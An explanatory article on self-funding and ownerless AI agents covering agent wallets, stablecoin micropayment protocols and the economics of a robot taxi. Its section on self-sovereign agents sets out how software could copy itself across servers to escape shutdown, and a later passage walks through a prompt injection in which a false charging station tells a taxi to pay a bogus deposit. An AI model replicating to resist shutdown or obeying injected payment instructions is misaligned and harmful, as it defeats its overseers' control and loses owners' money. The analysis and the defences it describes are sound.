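# Machines That Pay Their Own Way: The Legal Status and Risks of Self-Funding and Ownerless AI Agents

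## What a self-funding machine is and how it differs from a device that pays for its owner

A self-funding agent is software, or a software-controlled machine, that pays its running costs from its own earnings. It might sell file storage and use the income to rent the server it runs on, or sell taxi rides and buy its own electricity. It may have an owner, as a vending machine does. If no living person or existing organisation owns or controls it in practice, it is an ownerless agent. Programs that hold and spend digital money exist today, but a machine that nobody owns and that keeps itself going for years remains largely an idea, one that predates current AI.

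The usual example of a self-funding machine is a car that owns itself. Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer who helped develop Bitcoin's software, described one in a talk at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh. Duivestein (2014), in *The Future of Money*, dates the talk to 23 August 2013. Hearn called the car a thought experiment and was not building it. According to the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, passengers would find the car through an online market that Hearn named Tradenet. They would post a pick-up point and destination by phone, driverless taxis would quote prices, and passengers would choose by price, comfort and each car's record of completing its rides. The fares would pay for fuel, insurance, maintenance and human programmers to improve the car's code. The car would run each new version on half its pick-ups and compare the results before making the change permanent.

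In Hearn's scheme, cars with surplus earnings would pool them to order a new car from a factory, and the new car would pass part of its profits to its "parents" until it had paid off this "birth loan". If demand fell, a car could park and switch off for a while, or drive to another city to look for work. A car that ran out of money would go bankrupt and become available for salvage. David Bailey, who studies the car industry at Aston Business School, told the BBC that large fleets would buy and build more cheaply and so out-compete cars that owned themselves. Hearn himself thought that Google, Uber and similar companies might well dominate the roads.

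The car had forerunners that were purely software. *Autonomous agents* (Back, 1998), a message sent to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts in January of that year, proposed a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space, so that programs could pay their way on other people's computers. The programs could send their profits to their creators or spend them on spreading further. Back saw that such a program might pay its way while breaking into machines, and that liability would be an open question if computer owners could not vet all the code they hosted.

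*StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) describes a fuller design, for a file-storage service. Customers would pay in bitcoin for hosting and downloads, and the program would use the income to rent servers. It could not find new hosts by itself, so it would pay people for that information, and they would also fund each new copy. A new copy would start on probation, during which its parent program could shut it down and keep the funds. Once the copy had proved itself, its human backer would get the investment back with interest, and the copy would take control of itself. Maxwell wrote that such a program deals with people "as a peer, not as a tool", and Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* later used the same contrast to distinguish true agents. The phrase covers several different facts about a machine, and some can be true without the others.

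### How software can hold money

Banks open accounts for legal persons, meaning humans or organisations that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on blockchain systems for AI, says that machine agents have no inherent legal status and cannot use ordinary financial services or enter binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor them. Hearn chose Bitcoin because it does not restrict its wallets to people or organisations.

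Bitcoin records transactions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A wallet is an address on such a ledger that holds digital money, and a private key is the secret number that authorises spending from it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Future of the Web Looks a Lot Like the Bitcoin Blockchain* compares the arrangement to a puzzle that only the holder of the key can solve. The network checks the solution but does not check who or what produced it, so any program or person with the key can spend the money, including a thief who has copied it.

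Bitcoin's price changes too much for paying an electricity bill, and machine payments now mostly use stablecoins. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and the company that issues it holds reserves to back it. The two main ones are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT. Unlike bitcoin, they depend on a company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that both issuers can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain that holds or moves assets by fixed rules, could for example cap what a taxi's software spends in a day.

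One problem remains. Software runs on a computer, and whoever runs the computer can normally read what is in its memory, including a private key. Sealed hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that can keep a key secret even from the machine's operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys an agent or keeps it running. The Bitcoin Wiki describes the steps for a program that starts a copy of itself on a rented server:

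1. The parent program sends its code to the server. The copy has no wallet yet.
2. The copy enters the protected part of the processor, generates a private key there and locks it to the processor's current state. The server's owner sees only encrypted data.
3. The processor issues a proof that this code, and nothing else, was in control when it made the key.
4. The parent checks the proof and sends the copy some starting money.

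Allen and colleagues point out that users who rely on this protection must trust the manufacturer to have built the chip as promised and kept no copy of its secrets, and that attackers may still defeat the hardware.

### One taxi in three versions

Suppose a small company puts a self-driving taxi on the road. In the simplest version, the account taxi, passengers pay into the company's bank account and the charging station bills the same account. The taxi's software chooses when and where to recharge, but it holds no money. If the fares fall short, the company still owes for the electricity.

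The wallet taxi has its own address, where passengers pay in stablecoins, and its software uses the private key to buy electricity, tyres and computing time. The company keeps a copy of the key, so it can take out profits, add money in a bad month or stop the spending. Ownership has not changed, although the software now handles the money directly. Commercial services are moving towards this arrangement. In September 2026, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that Cloudflare, a cloud security company, was testing a system in which an agent pays a small USDC fee each time it uses an online service, without a human having to take out a subscription or enter a card number. Grigera Naón called it an expense account, which implies that someone owns the money the agent spends.

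The ownerless taxi's company has gone, and the only copy of the key is in sealed hardware. The taxi still carries passengers and pays its bills, but nobody can collect the profits, empty the wallet or answer a letter from a passenger's lawyer.

A machine could reach that state by design. A post on the blog metaquestions.me describes a hypothetical robot waiter that gives its builder a share of its takings until it has repaid the cost of building it, and then owns itself. Hearn's birth loan works the same way. A machine could also reach that state through neglect, if the software kept running after its operator died, lost interest or dissolved the company.

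The disappearance of the company matters in law because it leaves the taxi without a principal, the person for whom an agent acts and who is bound by what the agent does within its authority. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the standard American definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which both sides consent to an arrangement where the agent works for the principal and stays "subject to the principal's control". In computer science, an "agent" is a system that perceives its surroundings and picks the action it expects to score best on some measure. This meaning requires neither consent nor a principal, so all three taxis qualify. The account taxi and the wallet taxi also have a company that can tell them to stop, while the ownerless taxi has no one to give consent or exercise control.

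### Devices that bill their owners

Many ordinary devices already trigger purchases, and their contracts leave little doubt about who owes the money. Under Canon USA's ink replacement service, when a printer's cartridge falls below a set level, Canon's parent company notifies Canon USA, which ships a new one and charges the payment method the customer gave at enrollment. The agreement is between the customer and Canon USA, and the printer only sends a signal. Customers who no longer have the printer keep paying until they cancel.

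Electric cars work in much the same way. Under Tesla's *Payment Terms*, the account holder stays responsible for charging costs when another authorised driver uses the car. Rivian's *Charging Terms* (2024) make the account holder responsible for all charging costs and let the company take payment without further approval. Rivian calls the customer's stored payment methods a "Wallet", but Rivian and its payment companies run it, and the car holds no keys. The account is billed even when the car has a new owner. InsideEVs' *'Who's Paying For This?'* reproduces a comment in which the buyer of a used Tesla recalled that the previous owner had paid for three charging sessions. This is a single anecdote, but it is what one would expect from the terms.

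The account taxi belongs with these devices. It may make more decisions than a printer and earn far more than it costs, but a creditor still knows to bill the taxi's owner.

### Four questions to ask of any machine

People who call a machine "autonomous" tend to treat four separate questions as one: whether it buys things without approval for each purchase, whether it controls the key to its money, whether its earnings cover its costs, and whether anybody owns it.

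| | Buys without approval each time | Who can spend the money | Who bears the running costs | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink-ordering printer | Yes, by a fixed rule | The customer, and Canon USA by permission | The customer | The customer |
| Account taxi | Yes | The company | The company | The company |
| Wallet taxi | Yes | The taxi's software and the company | The taxi's earnings, with the company as a reserve | The company |
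| Ownerless taxi | Yes | The taxi's software alone | The taxi's earnings alone | Nobody |

Buying without approval is the least demanding of the four. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in commerce between AI agents, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as software built on language models that holds financial assets or means of payment, plans and carries out transactions without needing human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems. The definition expressly covers payment credentials lent to the software. An account taxi that used a language model to plan its purchases would therefore qualify, even though it owns nothing and controls no key.

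Sole control of a key does not make a machine self-funding either. A program could hold its key in sealed hardware but lose money every week and keep running only on donations. Conversely, the wallet taxi can cover all its costs while the company keeps a copy of the key. An abandoned car may have no owner without doing any of the other three things.

Controlling its own money, even in a secure wallet, also does not protect a machine's body. A commenter on the robot-waiter post at metaquestions.me objected that, unless the law protected the robot, a passer-by could treat it as abandoned and take it for parts.

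### Self-sovereign agents

The most careful attempt to define the far end of this range is recent. In April 2026 Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, described an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces with no continuing human part in its operation. They require four properties:

- operational independence: it performs tasks without human oversight in real time;
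- resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money, computing and services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor;
- persistence: it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability: it changes its methods or tools when conditions change.

Software can have these properties to different degrees, and Qu and colleagues distinguish four levels. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can end the program by withdrawing them. At Level 2, the agent can hold and spend funds by itself, and its expected income at least equals its running costs (the break-even condition), but it still depends on one host. A Level 3 agent can rent new servers, transfer its keys and memory to them and resume work there. It persists if new copies start faster than others can take them down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown in the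 paper's notation). At Level 4, the agent also rewrites its own strategies and code, tests the changes and reverses those that fail. Hearn's car, which would try out purchased code on half its pick-ups, was an early sketch of this ability.

The account taxi is at Level 1. The wallet taxi reaches Level 2 once its fares cover its costs, at least if the company leaves the spending to the software. The ownerless taxi is harder to place because none of the four levels refers to ownership. If its software runs on a single computer, it is also at Level 2, so having no owner does not raise its level. To reach Level 3, the software would have to be able to move elsewhere. Software can do that, but a car cannot copy itself through a cloud provider's website. The nearest equivalent for the car is Hearn's pooled savings, which would work only if a factory took the order.

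An agent could also be very hard to shut down and still have a living beneficiary, whom a court might be able to find. Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing the money when an agent makes copies. Each copy may keep its own wallet and all its revenue. All the copies may share one wallet that the developer set up, which lets the developer cut them off by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy may keep a private wallet and pay a kind of tax on its surplus into another wallet that the developer can reach. Qu and colleagues expect the last two arrangements, which pay the developer, to appear first.

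The paper covers only agents that pursue goals fixed by a developer, such as steady revenue or long survival, so "self-sovereign" does not mean that the software sets its own aims. It also assumes that these agents have no self-consciousness. The paper acknowledges that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when it was written, but considers one a near-term possibility.

### What a wallet does not change

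Allen and colleagues describe it as a misconception in their field that a crypto wallet makes an AI agent autonomous by letting it "survive" by itself. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, because it doesn't make the software more intelligent or prevent the server's administrator from switching it off. It provides automation, meaning that the agent can make payments without a human approving each one, but ordinary banking systems can offer that too. Allen and colleagues do see one advantage in blockchains, which can treat a machine's payment exactly like a person's and make it hard for anyone to block.

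Sealed hardware only partly resolves the objection. The company hosting the ownerless taxi's software cannot read the key, but it can still cut the power, which leaves the money in a wallet that nobody can open.

The two works agree on this point more than their titles suggest. Qu and colleagues accept that shutting down a Level 2 agent's host can disable it, however much money it has. They disagree with the sceptics about Level 3, arguing that no single provider or country can stop an agent spread across several, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That argument depends on software being able to copy itself onto outside computers unaided. Allen and colleagues, who treat unstoppable agents as a serious future threat, cite tests in which the AI models of the time managed many of the separate steps, such as renting servers and writing programs that spread themselves, but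 not the whole sequence. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. The argument is weaker still for a taxi, because somebody can tow the car even if a copy of its software is on a server abroad.

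## How a machine holds money and pays another machine

Several companies now offer "wallets" for AI agents, but who controls the money depends on how the wallet is set up. Anyone who wants to stop a taxi's spending or collect a debt from it needs to know who besides its software can move the funds.

### Five ways to give an agent money

| Arrangement | What the agent's software has | Who can take the money back |
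|---|---|---|
| Capped sub-account | A password that works up to a limit | The owner of the main account |
| Custodial wallet | Permission to request payments from a company that keeps the private key | The developer, through that company |
| Smart-contract wallet | A key that works within the contract's rules | Anyone to whom the contract gives that power, which may be nobody |
| Key in the agent's software | The whole private key | Anyone who has a copy |
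| Key in sealed hardware | The whole private key, locked in a chip | Nobody, unless the program allows it |

The wallets Cloudflare announced in August 2026 are of the first kind. Papper, in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, describes an Account Wallet, where the human customer can add and withdraw funds, and Virtual Wallets for the customer's agents. The customer sets each agent's allowance, its largest permitted payment and a list of approved sellers. The agent spends by sending an API key, a password that identifies a program to an online service. According to Fortune (2026), the money arrives by bank transfer and is converted into stablecoins. Papper argues for the cap on the grounds that an owner has little to fear from an agent with $10, which is still enough to try many services that cost a few cents each. At the time of the announcement, customers could only reserve a username, and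 the wallets were to follow.

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, launched a similar product on 11 June 2026. Riley (2026) reported in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* that users could connect assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to a Coinbase account. The agent works from either an isolated portfolio or the user's main account, where a mistake puts far more money at risk. Coinbase compared the product to giving the agent a gift card, but said in its announcement only that exact rules on trade size and total spending would come "soon". The surest limit at launch was therefore the amount a user put into the isolated portfolio. A Coinbase representative told The Block that the goal was an isolated sub-account for every agent (*Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade*).

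A custodial wallet has its own address on a blockchain, but a company keeps the private key and signs payments when instructed. Circle (2025) offers such wallets to developers, who create addresses, check balances and start transfers by sending commands to Circle's servers. A developer can empty the agent's wallet in the same way, and the agent cannot pay if Circle does not sign. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that companies which keep agents' wallets usually top them up from one central fund, so an agent with its own address may still be spending someone else's money.

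A smart-contract wallet might let the taxi spend $40 a day at approved charging stations and let the company withdraw the rest with a second key. Circle supplies wallets of this type too. The protection depends on the contract's code. If the contract has no withdrawal function for an owner, the company has no more power over the money than a stranger does.

The wallet taxi and its company each hold the key, and a technician who services the taxi's computer might be able to copy it too. Whoever sends a valid transaction first gets the money. Sealed hardware is meant to keep the key from both the technician and the company, but if the chip breaks and there is no backup, no one can ever move the money.

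An ownerless taxi could use any of the last three arrangements. It could not open a sub-account with Cloudflare or Coinbase, because both require it to be opened from a customer's account. If a taxi company dissolved and left a sub-account behind, the provider would still have a customer's name on file and could block the spending. Whichever arrangement the taxi used, the issuer could freeze its stablecoins.

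### One x402 payment from request to delivery

x402 is a protocol by which a server asks for payment inside an ordinary web request and software pays in stablecoins. Coinbase created it in 2025. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's technical standards had included for decades without anyone putting it to much use. Circle published a worked example in which an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, bought a risk report on a crypto wallet for one cent. The money was test currency and the report was a placeholder, but the steps are those of a real purchase:

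1. The agent asks the seller's server for the report.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain to use, the seller's address and a time limit.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation. This is a short message that gives the payer, the recipient, the amount, the period in which it is valid and a number that works only once.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
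5. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain. The facilitator also pays the network fee.
6. The blockchain moves one cent in USDC from the agent's address to the seller's.
7. The facilitator confirms the settlement, and the server sends the report.

The exchange takes seconds. Because the signature covers the recipient and the amount, the facilitator cannot redirect or increase the payment. The single-use number prevents anyone from submitting the payment twice. The agent needs only USDC, whereas without a facilitator it would also need the blockchain's own currency to pay the network fee.

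Circle describes the attraction for sellers as "Payment is the authentication". The agent had no account with the seller, and no human filled in a form. A charging station could sell electricity to a passing taxi on the same terms, knowing that the payment was good but not who owned the taxi. The public ledger adds little. Ling and colleagues explain that the facilitator appears as the sender of the transaction, so researchers have to recover the payer from the authorisation. Even then, one operator may control many paying wallets and the addresses that receive the money.

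An agent can use x402 without controlling its own key. In Circle's example, the wallet was custodial, so in step 3 the agent requested a signature from Circle's servers.

### Payments that carry a person's permission

An x402 signature proves to the seller that something with access to the key approved the payment, but not that a person wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, is meant to supply that evidence through mandates, which are user-signed records of what an agent may buy. A mandate is sent with the payment so that the other parties can check it. In Google's original design, a user who is present signs the final basket and price. A user who expects to be away signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit, and the agent may buy when an offer meets them.

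The taxi's company could sign a mandate for up to 60 kilowatt-hours a night at no more than 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the company later disputed a bill, the charging station's operator could show the signed mandate, although that would not settle whether the company is legally bound. An ownerless taxi has nobody to sign a new mandate. It could pay at a station that accepted plain x402, but not at one that required a mandate from a living customer.

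x402 and AP2 do different jobs, and one purchase can use both. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) lists them among four major standards that emerged within a year, each at a different layer of the payment. In *Enabling Machine-to-Machine Micropayments with Gateway and USDC* (2025), Circle planned to connect its x402 service to AP2, which it described as linking agents with humans and services.

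WeChat Pay, the Chinese payment service, involves the user even more. Its card for AI agents has a separate balance that the user tops up, according to *AI终于能自己花钱了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The agent can find a restaurant, apply a discount and prepare the payment, but the user must confirm every payment on a phone. This protects the user from unexpected charges, but it would not work for a taxi that has to pay for recharging at night when no one is available to confirm.

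### Why a card cannot carry a payment of a tenth of a cent

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, cite a standard American rate for online card payments, charged by the payment company Stripe, of 2.9% of the price plus $0.30. For a price of *p* dollars, the fee is 0.029*p* + 0.30. On a purchase of a tenth of a cent, that comes to:

0.029 × $0.001 + $0.30 = $0.300029

The fee is about 300 times the price. The seller would lose money on every sale below about 31 cents, where the fee equals the price (*p* = 0.029*p* + 0.30), and the fee would still take almost 33 cents of a one-dollar sale.

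Nearly all of this comes from the fixed 30 cents, which a seller can spread by sending one bill for many purchases. Ten thousand purchases at a tenth of a cent make a $10 bill, on which the fee is 59 cents, or 5.9%. So cards can handle tiny prices, as long as each purchase isn't a separate payment. But the buyer needs an account, and one side has to trust the other until the bill is settled. A taxi that uses the same charging company every night can manage that easily. x402 is more useful when a machine buys once from a seller it has never dealt with.

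Companies on both sides have begun to address the gap. Cloudflare has proposed a version of x402 with deferred payment, because programs that collect web pages in bulk often need a single combined charge and time for disputes. Adebayo (2026), in *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?*, reports that Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026 to handle payments as small as fractions of a cent.

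Blockchain fees can also exceed the value of a very small payment. Ling and colleagues put the network fees for 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, at about $355,583. That averages roughly a quarter of a cent per settlement, or 2.6 times the value of a payment of a tenth of a cent. The facilitator pays these fees for the agent, so a facilitator that handled only such small payments would need some other income.

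Circle (2026) describes a service named Nanopayments that settles payments in bulk. An agent first deposits USDC, then signs an authorisation for each purchase. Circle checks the authorisation, deducts the amount from the agent's balance in its own records and confirms the payment to the seller, who can deliver at once. Circle later settles thousands of payments in a single blockchain transaction and covers the network fee. Circle's *Nanopayments for agents* gives a range of $0.000001 to $1 million per transfer and states that Circle never has unilateral control over users' funds, because every transfer needs the user's authorisation. But the seller depends on Circle's records between the confirmation and the bulk settlement, which brings back some of the reliance on a company that blockchain payments were supposed to remove.

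### The robot dog that paid for its own charge

Circle's best-known demonstration of the service involved a robot dog called Bits. The robotics software company OpenMind supplied its software. *When Robots Pay Robots* (2026), a post on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, describes how the dog paid to recharge. OpenMind's software turned a sensor reading, such as a battery at 12%, into an instruction to buy electricity. A second OpenMind system gave the dog a blockchain identity to use with the charging station. The dog then paid in USDC through Nanopayments and recharged without waiting for the payment to settle on the blockchain.

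Published accounts disagree about when this happened. The December 2025 date comes from the announcement of the partnership. In a 2 December post, which SQ Magazine reproduces, OpenMind wrote that it was excited to work with Circle on standards for payments between machines, and added "More to come." Choo reported for the news site DigitalToday that Circle announced the successful test on 17 February 2026. Circle's own account, from March, does not give the day the dog recharged.

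The price has caused similar confusion. BlockEden.xyz gives it as $0.000001, but Circle's account and technical documentation both describe that figure as the smallest transfer the service can make. Circle does not give a price for the charge. A millionth of a dollar would be an odd price because, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it buys about 24 joules of electricity, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for a little over two seconds. The dog may not have spent real money at all, since in March 2026 Nanopayments was available only on test networks, where tokens have no cash value.

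In the demonstration, the robot dog decided to buy energy and paid for it without a person approving the purchase. Circle does not describe the dog doing any work to earn the money, so the demonstration did not show a self-funding machine. OpenMind also publishes instructions for giving other robots a wallet. One module reports the balance to the robot's software, and another lets the software pay for things such as electricity, computing or a ride in a driverless taxi. OpenMind warns that, with some prompts, a robot will take "inherently unpredictable" actions in the real world to increase its balance.

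### Where payments go wrong

Jin and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on faults in this kind of software. They collected 2,275 problem reports from 117 public projects that combine AI agents with blockchains. After filtering, they found 377 reports, from 75 projects, that described at least one of seven kinds of fault. They then checked whether the projects had responded substantively to the 376 reports that were still accessible, for example with an accepted repair, a diagnosis or usable advice.

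| Kind of fault | Reports | Substantive response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing security controls | 118 | 55 (of 117 accessible) |
| Gaps in documentation | 72 | 39 |
| Failures in installing or building the software | 72 | 52 |
| Poor monitoring and diagnosis | 68 | 42 |
| Failures of credentials or signing | 33 | 19 |
| Failures in reading from or writing to a blockchain | 22 | 7 |
| Failures in settling payments | 9 | 1 |

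Some reports fall into two categories. Of the 376 reports, 205 (54.5%) received a substantive response, 82 led only to administrative steps such as labelling or closing the report, and 78 had no visible response. The evidence on the other 11 was unclear.

These counts of complaints don't measure how often payments fail. There might be few reports of settlement faults because settlement usually works, or because few of the projects handle payments. Most of the security reports describe a missing safeguard, with no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Two language models classified each report and a third resolved their disagreements, which were sometimes large. One model classified 19 reports as blockchain failures and the other classified 113, and the final count after the third model's review was 22.

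A server can check that a signature is valid and deliver the goods before the money has moved. If the buying agent spends its balance elsewhere in the meantime, settlement fails and the seller is not paid. A project called Bindu, for example, could store a completed task's output even when the x402 settlement had failed. Its developers moved settlement ahead of the work and blocked delivery after a failed payment. In another project, a paid task could run after the signature check without any settlement. Another report described the opposite fault, in which a server rejected a payment that the buyer had authorised.

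A seller can sometimes reasonably deliver before a payment settles on the blockchain. Nanopayments allows this, but only after Circle has deducted the price from the buyer's deposit. A charging station that checked only a signature before supplying electricity would lack that protection, and it could not recover the electricity if the payment failed.

Missing permission checks put the agent's owner at risk instead of the seller. Teleton Agent, one of the projects in the study, had a "yolo" mode that let the agent run any command on its computer. On a machine that also stored a private key, a bad command could expose the whole wallet. Another project wrote its login credentials into ordinary activity logs. In a third, payment signing was not separate from the rest of the application, so an attack on the application could also have let the attacker sign payments. Its developers moved signing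 to a separate service that checks each request against a policy.

An attacker who manipulates the agent's instructions can steal money even when settlement works correctly and the key is well guarded. A language model reads both its owner's orders and a seller's reply as text, so it may treat a sentence in the reply as an order. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. A dishonest seller using x402 could put such a sentence in the payment terms, which include a free-text description of the goods, or in the purchased data returned to the agent. For example, a false charging station could add a line telling the taxi to pay a "deposit" to another address. If the taxi's software obeyed, it would produce a valid signature with the correct key, and the facilitator would relay the payment as usual. Jin and colleagues do not count such attacks as a separate kind of fault, but they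 recommend checking the destination, the amount and the user's intention before a sensitive action, and keeping the signing key apart from the model. A list of approved payees would block the false deposit, while a spending cap would only limit how much the thief could take.

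## How a machine earns enough for energy, repairs and upgrades

A machine that can pay its bills safely still has to earn the money for them. Qu and colleagues express the requirement for self-funding software in one line, the break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week. E[R] is its expected value, meaning the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. C_op is the total operating cost over the same period, and it has five parts:

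| Term | What it covers | Example for a taxi |
|---|---|---|
| C_inf | Running the AI model (inference) | Planning the day, answering passengers |
| C_tool | Outside tools and services | Maps and traffic data |
| C_cloud | Rented servers and storage | Booking records and backups |
| C_tx | Blockchain transaction fees | Paying a charging station in stablecoins |
| C_retry | Work wasted on failures and repeated attempts | Making a failed booking again |

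The price of inference can determine whether a software agent breaks even. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI programs that trade in financial markets, estimates the yearly bill by multiplying the number of trading days (D), the decisions per day (N) and the cost of one request to the model (C_req). By the same formula, a taxi that consults a model 200 times a day at one cent a request spends €2 a day, or €730 a year. At ten cents a request, it spends €20 a day.

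Qu and colleagues say that elaborate agent software raises costs by making a great many model calls, but the price of each call is falling quickly. They cite the Chinese developer MiniMax, which put the cost of running its M2.5 model at about one dollar an hour in some configurations. Even at that price, an agent running continuously would need about $24 a day for the model alone.

The costs of a physical machine also include energy, parts, labour, insurance, parking and eventual replacement. Replacement is the easiest to forget because no bill arrives until the machine wears out.

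### A taxi's daily budget

The following figures are invented, but they show how the condition works for the taxi on an average day.

| Item | Euros per day |
|---|---|
| Fares | 180 |
| Energy | −20 |
| Repairs (parts and labour) | −35 |
| Insurance | −25 |
| Parking and cleaning | −15 |
| Software and remote support | −30 |
| Replacement fund | −40 |
| **Surplus** | **15** |

"Software and remote support" covers all five software terms and the human who helps when the taxi gets stuck. The budget leaves out taxes and any loan that paid for the car. A taxi still repaying Hearn's "birth loan" at €15 a day would have nothing left over.

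If daily fare income falls by 20%, to €144, and costs stay at €165, the taxi loses €21 a day. A fall of just over 8% would eliminate the surplus. If income falls by 20% because the taxi carries fewer passengers, it also drives less, and if energy and repair costs fell by a fifth as well, the loss would be only €10 a day. A price war would be worse, because the taxi would drive just as far for less money.

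The taxi would not stop at once in either case. Without the €40 for replacement, its daily costs are €125, so with €144 in fares its wallet still grows by €19 a day. Someone who watched only the wallet would think the business was healthy, even though the taxi could not afford a new car when the current one wore out. At €40 a day, the replacement fund collects €14,600 a year.

An expected surplus is also no guarantee of survival, because a run of bad days can empty the wallet first. Suppose the daily result averages €15 but typically varies by about €60 either way (its standard deviation), and each day is independent of the last. A standard approximation for the chance of ever running out of money is

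exp(−2μx/σ²)

where μ is the average daily surplus, σ the standard deviation and x the starting reserve. With €100 in reserve, the chance is about 43%. With €300 it is 8%, and with €600 it is below 1%. Real bad days come in clusters, such as a quiet winter, so a real taxi would need more. If the average surplus is zero, the same model implies that the taxi will run out sooner or later, whatever its reserve. An agent that only just meets the break-even condition therefore needs a sponsor or a good deal of luck.

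This matters most for the ownerless taxi, which has no company to top up its wallet. Hearn told the BBC that a self-owning car could be programmed to make a little profit to cover hard times, "but not excessive amounts". A modest profit would be enough on the figures above, provided the car was allowed to save it.

Qu and colleagues point out that an agent need not be profitable all the time, or at every kind of work. It could run only when business is good. This suits software better than cars, because a program that is switched off costs almost nothing, while a parked taxi still needs a space and insurance, and still ages.

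### Buying energy

Energy is the taxi's simplest purchase. The software reads the battery level, estimates how much energy the next rides will use and compares prices at the stations the taxi can reach. The taxi should leave for a station while it still has enough charge to reach another, in case the first is broken or occupied. If the station has no robotic arm or wireless charger, someone has to plug in the cable, and the taxi may have to pay for that too.

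The taxi can check for itself how much electricity it received. At 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, €20 buys 50 kilowatt-hours. Some of that turns into heat during charging, so a gain of 45 kilowatt-hours in the battery would be normal. A gain of 35 would suggest a faulty battery, a faulty meter or a dishonest bill. If the taxi was paying in small instalments, it could stop paying, and it could charge elsewhere next time.

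### Hiring someone for repairs

Repairs are harder because the taxi has to pay people for their judgement. Its sensors can detect low tyre pressure, worn brake pads, an overheating motor or an unusual vibration, but they may miss a torn seat or a bad smell, so the software also needs reports from passengers and cleaners. It then has to decide whether the fault can wait, whether the car can drive to a garage and whether to pay for a tow truck.

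Finding people to do the work is easier now than when Hearn gave his talk. Qu and colleagues cite RentaHuman, a platform through which AI agents hire people for physical tasks. A taxi could use it to hire someone to change a tyre or photograph a dent. A garage might still want payment in advance, because it could not sue the taxi.

Checking the work is the weak point. The taxi can confirm that a warning has cleared, measure its braking distance on an empty road and compare photographs taken before and after the repair. It cannot easily tell whether the mechanic fitted a cheap part that will fail in three months, or whether the old part needed replacing. Human car owners have the same problem, but they can ask a friend, argue with the mechanic or go to court.

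A smart contract could hold part of the payment until the repair passes a test. But the contract can't inspect the car, so it depends on a report from either the taxi's own sensors or the garage, and one side has to rely on the other's report. An independent inspector would solve this, but the fee would come out of the €35. A large fleet could employ its own inspector and spread the salary over hundreds of cars.

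### Testing an upgrade

Before it can upgrade, the taxi has to detect that it is performing worse than similar cars, perhaps because it wins fewer bids for rides or uses more energy. It then hires a programmer and has to test whether the new code is better. Hearn suggested running the new code on half the pick-ups and comparing the results.

The software should choose between the old and new code at random for each ride, because otherwise the new code might get all the airport trips. Suppose the taxi makes 12 rides a day at an average of €15, with a standard deviation of €6, and the programmer promises 5% more income per ride. The taxi needs about 1,000 rides with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. At six rides a day for each version, the test takes more than five months. A fleet of 100 taxis could finish it in two days. Big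 fleets can therefore test upgrades faster, which adds to David Bailey's objection that they buy and build more cheaply.

If the programmer charges €900 and the promised gain of €9 a day is real, the upgrade pays for itself 100 days after the taxi fully adopts it, which is less time than testing it would take.

Half the rides would be far too few to test safety. Even after 1,000 rides without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about three crashes per 1,000 rides (at 95% confidence), or about 13 a year for this taxi. Changes to the driving software therefore need simulation and supervised trials before any passenger gets in. Hearn's method is better suited to testing prices or where the taxi waits for customers.

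The Level 4 agents that Qu and colleagues describe would test a change in isolation before deploying it, then monitor the results. They consider reliable self-modification an unsolved problem, because fixing one behaviour can break another. Hearn also noted that a computer can prove to outsiders which software it is running. An insurer could ask for that proof and refuse to cover a version it had not approved, which would give the taxi a financial reason not to rush changes to its software.

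### The robot that sold its paintings

The best-documented attempt to make a physical machine earn money and spend it on its own needs is an art project. In *Gaka-chu*, Ferrer, Berman and colleagues (2023) present what they call the first economically autonomous robot, a six-jointed arm that paints Japanese characters. The robot selects a keyword and paints it, and a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain auctions the painting online. The robot controls the income and uses it to order more materials from an online art shop. Like Maxwell's file-storage program, it is supposed to deal with people as a peer and not as a tool.

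During a six-month experiment, the robot sold four paintings, bought supplies and repaid its initial investors. Its funding and repayment are a small working example of Hearn's birth loan.

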